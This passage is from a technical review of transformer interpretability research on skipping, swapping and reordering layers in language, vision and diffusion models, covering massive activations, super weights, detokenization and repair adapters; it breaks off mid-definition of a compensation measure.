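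Middle layers could keep much of the earlier information in a format that other layers can use while also adding new directions, which would reconcile Henry's results with the tolerance for reordering. Henry's measurements don't show whether this happens, because they compare each layer's main direction, not how well a direction from an earlier layer still works in later ones. One could test this by training a probe at one middle layer and using it unchanged at the others.

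## Why the first and last layers cannot be skipped or swapped

The middle layers tolerate rearrangement largely because each makes a small change to a residual stream that many other layers have already shaped. Neither condition holds for the first and last layers. The first layer starts from bare embeddings, and no layer runs after the last one to correct its output.

### The first layer as an extension of the embedding

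Lad and colleagues propose that the first layer is an extension of the embedding. If so, it converts each token's vector from the format of the embedding table into the format that later layers received in training. Skipping the first layer gives the second layer raw embeddings instead, and every later layer then builds on the second layer's output.

The damage also depends on how much the first layer adds. Suppose an embedding has length 1 and the first layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 3. Skipping the layer then turns the stream about 72 degrees from its usual direction. Removing a perpendicular vector only a tenth as long as the stream would change the direction by about 6 degrees. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the first layer's contribution is nearly perpendicular to the embedding. They take this as a sign that the layer gathers context from neighbouring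 tokens, but a new vector for the token itself could also be nearly perpendicular.

Swapping the first two layers adds the second layer's contribution to the first layer's input. In Garcia's Jacobian measurements of GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-410M, the first layer was the most sensitive to its input.

The same weakness appears in other kinds of models. *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021) reports the effects of skipping layers in RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Skipping one layer often made little difference, but skipping the first could sharply lower scores on tests of grammar, sentence similarity and reading comprehension. *Dynamic layer selection in decoder-only transformers* (2024) describes skipping random layers of OPT-1.3B, a 24-layer language model. The final vectors were consistently less like the full model's when the first layer could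 be skipped.

Gromov and colleagues give a more general reason to expect early layers to matter more. An error introduced early passes through more layers before the output. This could explain a gradual decline in damage with depth, but it cannot explain a sharp drop between the first layer and the second, because the second has only one fewer layer after it.

Changing the first layer makes the model's predictions high-entropy. The model spreads its probability widely because the final stream does not point strongly towards any token's output vector. That could happen because a necessary computation is missing or because the later layers are processing an unfamiliar input, so we can't tell the cause from the high entropy either.

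### How much context the first layer reads

Lad and colleagues also write that the first layer is "*only* a function of the current token". This is true of one part of the layer in Pythia, but not of the whole layer. Pythia runs attention and the MLP side by side, so its first layer computes

x(2) = x(1) + Attention(Norm(x(1))) + MLP(Norm(x(1)))

*GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) describes the same arrangement in an earlier model, with a separate normalization step for each part, and says the arrangement is mainly for efficiency.

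At this point, the stream at each position holds only that token's embedding. This is the MLP's only input, so it produces the same vector every time a given token occurs. One could calculate that vector once for every token in the vocabulary and store it in the embedding table without changing the model's output. This MLP is therefore literally an extension of the embedding. The attention part, however, also uses the embeddings of earlier tokens, so the layer's total contribution depends on context.

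In GPT-2, even the first MLP depends on context, because its input includes what attention has added. GPT-2 also adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so the same token starts with a different vector at each position.

Skipping the first layer leaves every token's embedding in the residual stream, where attention in the second layer can read it, but in a form that the second layer never received in training. Lad and colleagues therefore also go too far when they infer that the rest of the network cannot access the immediate context.

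### Joining word pieces

Tokenizers split many words into pieces, and a model has to combine the pieces before it can use the word's meaning, a process researchers call detokenization. To find attention heads that do this, Lad and colleagues compared 16-token sequences that ended in a four-token word, such as "refurbishments", with sequences that did not. In Pythia 2.8B, they found a head in layer 2 that moves information from the earlier pieces to the last one. The last piece attended most strongly to the first, a pattern that was absent from the comparison sequences.

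*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) examines GPT-2's weights without running the model on any text. It finds that the weights of some heads in GPT-2's first layer favour attention from "iens" to "sap", the two pieces of "sapiens".

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested which parts of Llama 2 7B cause the pieces of a split word to combine. They split words that the model normally reads as one token, then compared the stream at the last piece with the stream for the intact word, near the end of the model. In the fifth of words with the highest similarity, the model's top prediction for the next token was the same for both versions 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. The split "ad" + "vanced" worked well, but after "advance" + "d", the model predicted continuations such as "raft", apparently treating the "d" as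 the start of a new word.

To find where the model combines the pieces of a split word, they copied the output of one part of the model from a split it handles well into one it handles badly. Llama 2 7B combines "po" + "or" well but "err" + "or" badly. Copying the second layer's attention output at "or" from "po" + "or" into "err" + "or" moved the result 53% of the way towards "poor". Copying anything from the first layer had no effect. When the two splits shared their first piece instead of their last, as in "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", copying the second layer's MLP output closed 53% of the gap, while copying its attention output closed only 1%. Attention therefore brings in the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last one.

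Given these results, the loss of word joining is probably not the main reason the first layer is sensitive. In Llama 2 7B, the joining happens mostly in the second layer. Setting that layer's MLP output to zero at a word's last piece lowered the similarity to the intact word from 0.95 to 0.78. The first layer still helps prepare for the joining, because setting its MLP output to zero at the same piece did about as much damage.

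The timing in other models also suggests that a failure to join word pieces doesn't fully explain the damage from skipping the first layer. Across 12 models, Busigin and Pinter found that those with rotary position encoding needed one to five layers to join two-piece words, while those with learned position vectors needed five to ten. GPT-2 has learned position vectors, so damage from lost joining should be spread over several layers. Yet in Garcia's tests of GPT-2 Medium, skipping the first layer did far more damage than skipping the sixth. In addition, many common words are single tokens, so a failure to join pieces would not directly affect them.

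### Large activations and attention sinks

In many language models, the first token's residual stream contains a few numbers hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual. Researchers call these massive activations. They typically appear suddenly at an early layer, and the residual connections carry them through the middle layers almost unchanged.

Massive activations are closely linked to attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of the attention despite carrying little information. Softmax makes each head's attention weights add to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. The spare attention can go to the first token because heads gather almost nothing from it. Suppose a head reads 100 tokens and scores the first one 8 points above all the others. The first token gets 97% of the attention, and the head adds very little to the stream. If all the scores become equal, 99% of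 the attention goes to the other tokens, and the head adds an average of their contents.

Large numbers can also matter through normalization. Qiu argues in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models* that they rescale the rest of the vector. Losing one of them can therefore change every part of a layer's input. For example, if a vector has one entry of 100 and 99 entries of 1, RMSNorm divides every entry by about 10, so the small ones become about 0.1. If the large entry changes to 1, normalization leaves the others at 1 instead of reducing them to 0.1.

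In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) removed only the first layer's MLP output at the first token in Llama 3 8B. The massive activation did not form, and the first token's vector stayed at most twice as long as the others instead of growing at least a hundred times longer. The share of heads that used the first token as an attention sink fell from 85–100% to zero. These measurements cover the model's internal state, so they do not show how much its predictions got worse.

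The experiment may also explain the compression that Skean and colleagues measured in middle layers. One huge vector can dominate a measure of how widely a text's vectors spread out. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented the huge vector from forming, most of the compression disappeared. The compression is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed about how the other tokens change.

In some models, a layer after the first creates the massive activation. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced it to the second layer in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, the third in the original Llama 7B and the fourth in Llama 2 13B. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, located it in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, with attention sinks starting in the next layer. Skipping the first layer in these models could still prevent the activation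 indirectly, by changing the input to the layer that creates it.

The location of the massive activation in Qwen3-4B may explain why skipping layer 6 (counting from 0) of Qwen3-8B did so much damage in Garcia's tests. Both models have the same number of layers, so the activation may well arise at or near layer 6 in Qwen3-8B. If so, the damage there and at the start of Llama 3 8B could have the same cause. Measuring the first token's vector in Qwen3-8B before and after layer 6 would show whether the activation arises there.

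Yu and colleagues also found that a single weight in Llama 7B, which they called a super weight, produces most of a massive activation. Setting that weight to zero, which removes most of the activation, lowered average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 70.1% to 35.1% and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.7 to 1,211. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

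The altered model shifted its predictions towards common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original assigned "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the top prediction was "the", at only 9.0%. Lad and colleagues saw similarly uncertain output after changing the first layer, but the two results may not have the same cause.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal with published super weights in five models. Perplexity rose enormously in all five, from 9.6 to about 42,000 in OLMo-7B. Removing weights chosen by size alone from five other models had no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal, but the test cannot establish this because those other models may have critical weights that are not the largest.

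A transformer can also learn to work without massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes earlier work in which models with explicit learned attention biases did not form them. It also describes a change to training that suppressed them but left attention sinks in place. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that sinks can form without massive activations. A frozen model may depend on its massive activations because it learned to use them, even though another design could have worked without them.

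### From the last layer to the vocabulary

The final normalization and the output matrix give token v the score

s_v = w_v · Norm(x(L+1))

where w_v is that token's output vector, its own part of the output matrix. An error in the last layer's contribution enters every score directly. An error in a middle layer can still shrink or grow as later layers respond to it.

The last layers also make large contributions. Csordás and colleagues found that, relative to the stream's length, layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B generally change the stream less than those in the first half, but the changes grow again in the last few layers. Lad and colleagues found that MLP outputs grow longer towards the end of all 16 models they studied.

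The argument that a swap should do much less damage than a skip assumes that each layer's contribution is small relative to the residual stream, so it is weaker when the contributions are large. If two layers' contributions are each half as long as the stream, skipping one layer causes a relative error of about a half, and swapping the two still causes an error of about a quarter.

Late layers often remove the massive activation as well. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) attributes its sudden decay to a layer's negative eigenvalues. When the input points in certain directions, such a layer produces an output that points the opposite way, which can cancel a large vector already in the residual stream. Skipping the layer would leave the large vector in place, but this probably explains little of the damage from skipping the last layers, because the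 vector belongs to the first token and can affect other tokens only through attention.

### Neurons that raise and lower token scores

The last layers also determine how confident a prediction is. Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. Multiplying that vector by the output matrix shows how the neuron would directly change each token's score, ignoring the final normalization and any later layers.

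Lad and colleagues used this calculation to identify two kinds of neurons. Both leave most tokens' scores almost unchanged and strongly affect a few. Prediction neurons raise those few scores, while suppression neurons lower them. Prediction neurons begin to appear around the middle of the stack and are most common about 85% of the way through. Suppression neurons outnumber them in the final layers.

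Lowering the scores of wrong tokens can matter as much as raising the score of the right one. Suppose the right token has a score of 5 and 1,000 unlikely tokens each have a score of 0. The right token gets only 13% of the probability, because the small shares of the others add up. If the last layer lowers the others' scores by 3, the right token's share rises to 75%, although its score has not changed. Skipping that layer would leave the right token's share at 13%.

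Lad and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activity of 32 of these neurons to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Suppression neurons gave the best results individually, but groups of prediction neurons did better than any single neuron. This shows that the neurons carry information about the next token, but not how much the model's output depends on it. A more direct test would be to turn off only the suppression neurons in the last layer and compare the rise in entropy with the rise from skipping the whole layer.

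### Swapping the last two layers

Swapping the last two layers keeps every suppression neuron, but both layers receive altered inputs, and no later layer can correct the resulting errors. In Lad and colleagues' tests, this swap made some models' predictions very uncertain but left GPT-2 models' predictions largely unchanged.

The best available explanation is a difference in sensitivity. The last layer of Pythia-410M is more than five times as sensitive to its input as that of GPT-2 Medium, as measured by Garcia's Jacobian norms. The same swap should therefore tend to cause a larger error in Pythia, although the norms measure only worst-case sensitivity.

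GPT-2 XL's large number of layers cannot fully explain the tolerance, because Lad and colleagues describe the tolerance as a feature of the GPT-2 models generally, and GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers.

Suppression neurons may partly explain why a swap harms some model families more than others. In the best-performing Phi models, about 25% of the neurons in a layer are suppression neurons and nearly 15% are prediction neurons. Lad and colleagues report that these densities are five to eight times those in GPT-2 and three to seven times those in Pythia. A swap does less damage to a model whose last layers reshape the predictions less. But Pythia's densities are fairly close to GPT-2's, so they could not easily explain a large difference between those two families.

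### Lost function or unfamiliar input

There are two broad explanations for why skipping or moving the first or last layers damages a transformer's performance. The missing or displaced layer may perform a function that no other layer can. Alternatively, the other layers may still be functional but fail because their input is unlike anything they received in training. Researchers can try to distinguish between these explanations by restoring only part of what an intervention removed.

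| Test | What it restores | What remains missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale the stream | The usual size of the whole vector or of each coordinate | Most of the layer's computation |
| Add the layer's average contribution | The part that is the same for every token | Differences between tokens and contexts |
| Restore only the massive activation | A few large numbers, usually at the first token | The rest of the layer's contribution |
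| Fit a small adapter, such as a linear map | Whatever a matrix can estimate from the token's own stream | Nonlinear computation and information from other tokens |

If a simple correction restores performance, performance fell mostly because the other layers received unfamiliar input. If even a flexible correction fails, the model has probably lost a function. This test never separates the two causes perfectly, because an adapter used as the correction can also learn to perform part of the missing function.

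Rescaling the whole vector is the weakest of these tests, because normalization cancels the change before the next layer processes the stream. Rescaling individual coordinates can have a larger effect, because it changes the stream's direction.

Yu and colleagues set Llama 7B's super weight to zero, then restored only the massive activation at the layer where it normally appears. Average accuracy rose from 35.1% to 50.1%, which they describe as recovering about 42% of the loss.

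That figure probably makes the recovery look larger than it was. Perplexity fell only from 1,211 to 721, compared with 5.7 in the original model, so the repair reversed about a tenth of the rise in loss. Two of the seven benchmark scores also returned to their original values to two decimal places, which may be an error in the published table. The other five stayed far below their original values, and on those five alone the recovery was about 31%.

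The massive activation explains only part of the super weight's effect. Yu and colleagues note that the weight influences the same coordinate for every token, so the rest of the damage may come through the other tokens. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) reports a compatible result for a compressed early MLP in Llama 2 7B, where restoring the super weight was necessary but not sufficient to recover the layer's normal activations.

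*Ghosted Layers* (Yun, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compares several adapters after removing a block of layers. It treats the damage as the result of unfamiliar input. The paper's own method records the streams before and after the block on a small set of texts, then calculates the matrix that best converts one into the other. The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks for Llama 3.1 8B, where guessing would score about 36%.

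| Repair | 7 of 32 layers removed | 11 of 32 layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| Rescale each coordinate (Prune&Comp) | 47.3% | 43.0% |
| Rotate, rescale and rotate back (LinearPatch) | 53.3% | 52.4% |
| Unrestricted linear map (Ghosted Layers) | 60.0% | 53.9% |
| Full model | 67.8% | 67.8% |

With seven layers removed, rescaling recovered 18% of the lost accuracy and the unrestricted map recovered 69%. The map works on each token separately, so much of the damage was repairable without the missing attention. With 11 layers removed, the map recovered only 40%. A longer block probably performs more computation that a single matrix cannot reproduce.

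These blocks were also relatively easy to replace, since the method selects places where the stream changes little. The first layer is a harder case because it changes the stream so much. The damage from swapping the first two layers still suggests that unfamiliar input is important there, because both layers run and every token's embedding is available, but neither layer receives its usual input. However, the first layer's usual conversion may also fail in its new position, so the swap does not rule out a lost function as a cause of the damage.

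Pythia would allow a cleaner test. After skipping its first layer, one could add back the MLP's output, which is a fixed vector for each token. If the model recovered, the first layer's essential role would be to extend the embedding. If it did not, the missing attention output would probably be the cause. Adding back each token's average attention output would then show whether the model needs the actual context or only an input similar to what later layers usually receive. A linear map fitted to the raw embeddings could also show whether converting them is a simple change of format or requires the MLP's nonlinear computation.

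Skipping the last layer and swapping it with another cause damage for different reasons. When the last layer is skipped, only the final normalization and the output matrix follow, so no later layer can fail because of an unfamiliar input. The most likely cause of the damage is the loss of the last layer's own adjustments to the scores, though the output matrix was also trained on streams that included them. A swap keeps both layers, so its damage must come mainly from their changed inputs.

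## Vision transformers compared with language models

Vision transformers are built from nearly the same kind of layer as language models, so researchers can skip, swap and reorder their layers in the same ways. Vision transformers also still work after losing almost any single layer except the first. The evidence on layer order is harder to compare, because the main experiment on vision transformers shuffled every layer, while most tests on language models kept the outer layers in place.

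### Patches, a class token and two-way attention

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and uses a learned matrix to turn each patch into a vector. An image of 384 × 384 pixels, cut into patches of 16 × 16, gives 576 patches. The model adds one more vector, the class token, which starts out the same for every image. Attention moves information from the patches into the class token, and a classifier predicts the image's class from that token after the last layer.

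A language model makes a prediction at every position, so an error in any token's residual stream directly affects a prediction. In an image classifier that predicts from the class token, an error in a patch's stream affects the prediction only if attention carries it into that token.

In a vision transformer, every patch can attend to every other patch, while a token in GPT-2 or Llama can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. BERT also has two-way attention and a class token, which makes it the closest language model for comparison.

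Training often differs as well. Many developers train vision transformers with stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen layers on each training pass. A layer trained this way has already processed inputs that lack an earlier layer's contribution.

### Removing layers

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) reported the first results in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*. They tested four designs, each pre-trained on three image collections of different sizes and then fine-tuned on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. ViT-B has 12 layers and ViT-L has 24. The number after the slash in a model's name is the width of a patch in pixels. The table gives the accuracy of the unaltered models.

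| Pre-training images | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/32 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 73.4% | 77.9% | 71.2% | 76.5% |
| 12.8 million | 81.3% | 84.0% | 81.0% | 85.1% |
| 300 million | 80.7% | 84.1% | 84.4% | 87.1% |

Removing any single layer except the first from the frozen models caused no substantial loss of accuracy. The larger models and those pre-trained on the smallest collection lost the least accuracy.

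They then removed several randomly chosen layers, always keeping the first layer, and tried 25 random choices for each number of layers removed. Accuracy fell gradually as they removed more layers, and fastest in the smaller models. Part of this difference arises because one layer is 8% of a 12-layer model but only 4% of a 24-layer one.

Models pre-trained on more images were less robust to these removals. Bhojanapalli and colleagues suggest that such models make fuller use of their layers, and the accuracies in the table support this. With 1.3 million images, the 24-layer models were less accurate than the 12-layer ones, so it is unsurprising that the models could lose some layers. With 300 million images, the 24-layer models were three to four points more accurate. Similarly, Garcia found that neighbouring layers in Pythia became harder to substitute for each other as training went on.

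Bhojanapalli and colleagues also tested removing only the attention parts or only the MLPs. Removing MLPs did less harm than removing the same number of attention parts. They report that in language models, removing attention parts tends to do less harm.

### What the later layers do to the class token

Bhojanapalli and colleagues also compared the vectors after each layer with those after all the other layers. When they included all tokens, the vectors were highly correlated across a large group of later layers, as if those layers did very little. But the class token's vector changed slowly in the early layers and rapidly in the later ones.

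The two results are compatible because 576 of the 577 tokens in such an image are patches, so the class token has little effect on a measure that covers all the tokens. High similarity between layers can therefore mislead here too, because a layer that seems to change almost nothing can still rewrite the class token, the one vector that the classifier reads.

An experiment on attention gives more direct evidence of this division of work. In selected layers of a ViT-B/16, the researchers blocked attention between patches, leaving only attention between patches and the class token. This had relatively little effect on accuracy in the last layers but caused a large drop in the first layers. The patches evidently exchange most of their information early, and the later layers mainly collect the result.

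Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, found a similar division in DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. The class token changed direction most sharply in the late layers. Small random changes to the token also affected its final direction more when they were made late.

Removing the last layer was not especially harmful in the 2021 study, although it is in some language models. This may be because updates to the class token are spread across several late layers. Accuracy may also understate the damage, because it does not fall when the model becomes less confident but still ranks the right class first.

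### Shuffling all the layers

*LayerShuffle* tested two 12-layer vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B, with their layers in the original order and in random orders. It then fine-tuned copies of both for up to 20 passes through ImageNet, using a new random layer order for every batch of images. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, where guessing would score 0.1%.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Original order | Random order |
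|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Ordinary | 82.6% | 0.13% |
| | Random orders | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| DeiT-B | Ordinary | 81.2% | 0.12% |
| | Random orders | 76.6% | 66.6% |

Putting all 12 layers in random order reduced the ordinary vision transformers to guessing. Sun and colleagues shuffled only the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, so the gradual decline they found is not comparable. Shuffling all 12 layers leaves the first layer in place only one time in 12, and losing that layer alone causes severe damage. BERT is a better match because it also has 12 layers. Zhao and colleagues found that it typically fell to chance when three or fewer layers kept their places.

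Fine-tuning with random layer orders restored most of the lost accuracy but lowered accuracy in the original order by five to seven points. The models still did better in that order, probably because their weights came from ordinary training.

The researchers also tested whether the layers need information about their position. Giving each layer its position as an input changed accuracy with the layers in random order by less than one point, raising it slightly in ViT-B/16 and lowering it slightly in DeiT-B. In another version, they added a small classifier to every layer to identify the layer's current position from its output. The classifiers were right 99.99% of the time. These layers did not receive their position as an input, so the information must have come from the stream. However, the researchers trained the classifiers together with the rest of the model, so earlier layers could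 have learned to add position information to the stream for the classifiers to use. The stream in an ordinary vision transformer may not indicate depth as clearly.

A layer of the fine-tuned ViT-B/16 also produced different kinds of output at different depths, and it generally added more to the class token near its original position than far from it. In the ordinary model, a layer added about as much wherever it ran. Part of the tolerance gained from fine-tuning may therefore come from layers adding little when their input is unfamiliar. This differs from the robustness of frozen language models, where a layer moved by one position usually adds much the same thing as before.

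### Replacing layers within and between groups

Jacobs and colleagues grouped DINOv2's 12 layers by the similarity of their outputs and called the groups blocks. Their method compares each token's vectors at different layers by cosine similarity, then chooses boundaries that make the layers within each block as similar as possible. When set to find three blocks, it produced layers 1–7, 8–10 and 11–12.

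They then replaced one, two or three layers of the frozen model with other layers. They call this swapping, but it is replacement, because the overwritten layer no longer runs. Accuracy on ImageNet held up when the new layer came from the same group and collapsed when it came from a different one. Replacement is a demanding test, so this is good evidence that some layers within a group can perform one another's function.

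Distance could also explain much of the contrast. Two layers in the same group are 2.4 positions apart on average, while two layers in different groups are 5.5 apart. Replacing layer 7 with layer 6, and then with layer 8, would separate the two explanations, because both replacements are one position away but only layer 8 is in a different group.

### Why a trained imitation shows less

Jacobs and colleagues then tested whether a few layers, each run many times, could imitate all of DINOv2. The version of their imitation, Raptor, with two distinct layers runs the first seven times and the second five times, so it takes as many steps as the original. They trained Raptor to reproduce DINOv2's vectors after every layer, then compared the models on three tasks by fitting linear classifiers or predictors to their outputs.

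| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor, two distinct layers | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Raptor, three distinct layers | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Raptor, four distinct layers | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2, small version | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |
| DINOv2, the imitated version | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |

The imitation recovered 96% of the original's ImageNet accuracy with two layers and 98% with three. It was weaker on tasks that need detail from every patch. The two-layer version reached only 83% of the original's score for segmentation, which assigns each part of an image to an object or surface. Even the four-layer version did worse than the small DINOv2 on segmentation and on estimating distances.

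Raptor's weights are new, so the high ImageNet figures don't show that DINOv2's own layers are interchangeable. Suppose one layer adds 4 to its input and the next adds 2, so that 1 becomes 5 and then 7. A new layer could learn to add 4 to small numbers and 2 to larger ones. Run twice, it would also turn 1 into 5 and then 7. But replacing the second original layer with the first would give 9.

A single layer can do different work at different steps. In *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) trained a vision transformer from scratch with one layer that runs 12 times. It reached 77.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.9% for an ordinary 12-layer model trained the same way. Attention picked out the main object best around the middle of the run, but accuracy began to rise sharply only after about six steps.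 A narrower version reached only 68.1%, compared with 78.2% for its ordinary counterpart, so a repeated layer needs enough width to do these different kinds of work.

To help distinguish its steps, Raptor also gives each of its layers the number of the layer it should imitate, and the layer rescales its output accordingly.

In smaller-scale experiments by Jacobs and colleagues, Raptor imitated untrained vision transformers better than trained ones. This weakens the evidence that successful imitation reflects learned structure. Layers with random weights have learned no common function, so some of Raptor's success must come from the architecture. Even so, imitations of a model fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, were often clearly more accurate when their groups followed the similarity boundaries than when the boundaries were random.

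The replacement test on frozen DINOv2 is stronger evidence about how the trained model works than Raptor, which shows that a model with fewer distinct layers can be trained to do nearly the same job.

### The effect of stochastic depth

If training skips each of 12 layers with 20% probability, all 12 run on only about 7% of passes. When two successive layers contribute f and g, the second sometimes receives x + f(x) and sometimes only x, so training optimises it for both inputs. This should favour a small J_g f, the interaction term that is lost when the two layers run in parallel or swap places.

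Jacobs and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-100 with stochastic depth, which randomly skips layers during training, and varied the probability of skipping. As the probability rose, the outputs of different layers became more similar, Raptor imitated the models more accurately, and classification accuracy improved. The researchers excluded models with probabilities of 70% or more because their training behaved abnormally. The results support the claim that stochastic depth makes layers' outputs more similar and models easier to imitate, but the experiment did not measure how well the models tolerate skipping or swapping layers.

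The *LayerShuffle* experiments come closer to testing that. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned ViT-B/16 with LayerDrop, which also skips whole layers at random during training. With nine of its 12 layers in the original order, this model scored between 70% and 80%. With its layers in random order, it failed no matter how many they kept.

Training with stochastic depth evidently doesn't prepare a model for a full shuffle. When training skips a layer, the others still run in the usual order, so no layer receives output from one that should come after it. A random order of 12 layers also reverses the order of 33 pairs of layers on average, so the failure doesn't show whether stochastic depth makes swapping two neighbouring layers less harmful. In Veit and colleagues' convolutional networks, stochastic depth only slightly increased resistance to layer deletion.

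### Obstacles to a fair comparison

Vision transformers and language models are most clearly alike at the first layer. They are also similar in tolerating the loss of one middle layer, though it is harder to compare how much tolerance each has.

- The vision models in these tests usually have 12 or 24 layers, while the language models often have 32 or more, so one layer is a larger share of a vision model.
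- The vision results count correct answers among 1,000 classes, one per image. Many language results use perplexity or KL divergence, which register small changes at every position.
- Bhojanapalli and colleagues had fine-tuned their models on the task they tested. Llama 2 and Pythia had no such training for most of their benchmarks.
- None of these vision studies swapped two neighbouring layers of an ordinary model or shuffled only its middle layers.

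A closer comparison would shuffle layers 3 to 10 in both ViT-B/16 and a 12-layer language model such as GPT-2 Small, then measure the KL divergence between each shuffled model's predictions and the original's. This measure would work for both because both models output probabilities. The models would still differ in their training and in the number of possible answers.

### Images inside a language model

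Vision-language models allow a comparison within one set of weights. A vision encoder turns an image into tokens, and a language model processes them with the text. *SAGE* (2026) reports the familiar result that LLaVA-1.5, one such model, tolerates skipping some whole layers better than others, and that some of its early layers are more sensitive.

Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Skip-It?*, examined what happens when only the image tokens skip layers. They found that image tokens were largely redundant in both the early and late layers of several models. Their measures of redundancy predicted where skipping would do little damage.

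The early result contrasts with the usual sensitivity of the first layer. Image tokens may depend less on the language model's first layers because they have already passed through the vision encoder's many layers, while text tokens enter as bare embeddings. This would fit the idea that the first layer mainly prepares raw embeddings for the rest of the model.

The late result resembles the way patches in an ordinary vision transformer can stop exchanging information near the end of a classifier. The answer is text, so image tokens matter only as long as text tokens attend to them. Once that attention becomes small, the image tokens can drop out with little effect.

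Hartman and colleagues also proved, under assumptions about smoothness, that if a layer barely changes a vector's direction, the best possible predictor based on the layer's output does about as well as the best one based on its input. The result is weaker for a frozen model, because its later layers are not the best possible predictors for an altered input and may perform badly after a change that a newly trained predictor could handle.

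### Diffusion transformers

Diffusion transformers generate images by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. The whole stack of layers runs at every step, so a skipped layer is missing each time.

In *Stable Flow*, Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues (2024) skipped each of the 57 layers of FLUX.1-dev, one at a time. They generated images from 64 prompts, with 15 steps per image, and measured how closely the results resembled those of the full model. Skipping layer 0 produced pure noise. Skipping layer 18 changed the overall structure and the identity of the subject, while skipping layer 56, the last one, altered textures and fine details. Skipping layer 5 or layer 52 changed little.

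They identified ten "vital" layers: 0, 1, 2, 17, 18, 25, 28, 53, 54 and 56. They concluded that the influential layers are spread through the stack and that a layer's position has no simple relation to its importance. The list looks more regular when compared with the model's design. Layers 0, 1 and 2 are at the very start, and layers 53, 54 and 56 are at or near the end. Layers 17 and 18 are at the boundary where, according to *DiFuse* (2026), FLUX switches from handling text and image in separate streams to handling them in one.

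Only layers 25 and 28 lack such an explanation. When Avrahami and colleagues repeated the ranking with four measures of image similarity, these two layers were in the top ten under two measures, but additional early layers took their places under the other two. FLUX therefore resembles language models more than the conclusion suggests. Its start and end are sensitive, and it has another sensitive region where the architecture changes. Stable Diffusion 3 fits this pattern less well, since its vital layers were 0, 7, 8 and 9, with none near the end.

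In *Calibri*, Tokhchukov, Mirzoeva and colleagues (2026) also skipped single layers of FLUX, but scored the images with a model of human preferences. Skipping certain layers occasionally raised the score. They then searched for better strengths for the layers' contributions throughout the model. Human raters preferred the adjusted model's images in 52% of comparisons and the original's in 41%. There was room for improvement because training had set the original strengths for removing noise rather than for pleasing viewers.

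In diffusion transformers too, similar outputs from neighbouring layers don't necessarily mean that whole layers can be removed. *Rethinking Cross-Layer Information Routing in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports similarities above 0.9 between neighbouring deep layers of a 28-layer model and interprets them as a sign of redundancy. But in compression tests on FLUX, *Importance-Aware Low-Rank Distillation of Diffusion Transformers* (2026) finds redundancy in individual weight matrices throughout the network rather than in whole layers. These are different models, but the second result suggests that a diffusion transformer can have considerable redundancy even if few of its layers can be removed entirely.

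## Why surviving a layer's removal does not show that the layer does nothing

A layer may be useful even if a model's score barely falls when researchers skip it. Skipping the layer only shows how well the rest of the model works without it. Another layer may do the same job, later layers may make up for the loss, or the test may miss the damage.

### Two layers with the same job

Suppose layers A and B each add 12 to the right token's score, and 1,000 other tokens have scores of 0. The softmax function then gives these results:

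| Layers that run | Score of the right token | Probability | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 24 | almost 100% | 0.000 |
| Only one of them | 12 | 99.4% | 0.006 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.1% | 6.9 |

Skipping one layer at a time would make both look nearly worthless. Adding the two losses would predict a loss of 0.012 nats with both layers skipped, but the actual loss is 6.9 nats. Both layers do something, but each is redundant while the other runs.

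Su and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since removing two nearby groups of layers together did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. But Llama 2 7B collapsed when copies of one layer replaced its middle layers, which shows that real layers overlap only partly in what they do.

### Separating direct and total effects

In the example above, layer B does the same thing whether or not layer A runs. But a later layer can also change what it does when an earlier one is removed. To detect this, researchers compare two measures of a component's importance.

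The direct effect is what a component itself adds to a token's score. The final stream is the sum of all contributions, so the score is a sum too, as long as the final normalization divides by a fixed number r. If u is the token's output vector, including the learned scale of the normalization, then

direct effect of layer l = (u · f_l) / r

The total effect is the change in the score when researchers remove the component and let every later layer respond. If nothing responded, the score would fall by exactly the direct effect. The difference is the compensation:

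compensation = change in the score + direct effect

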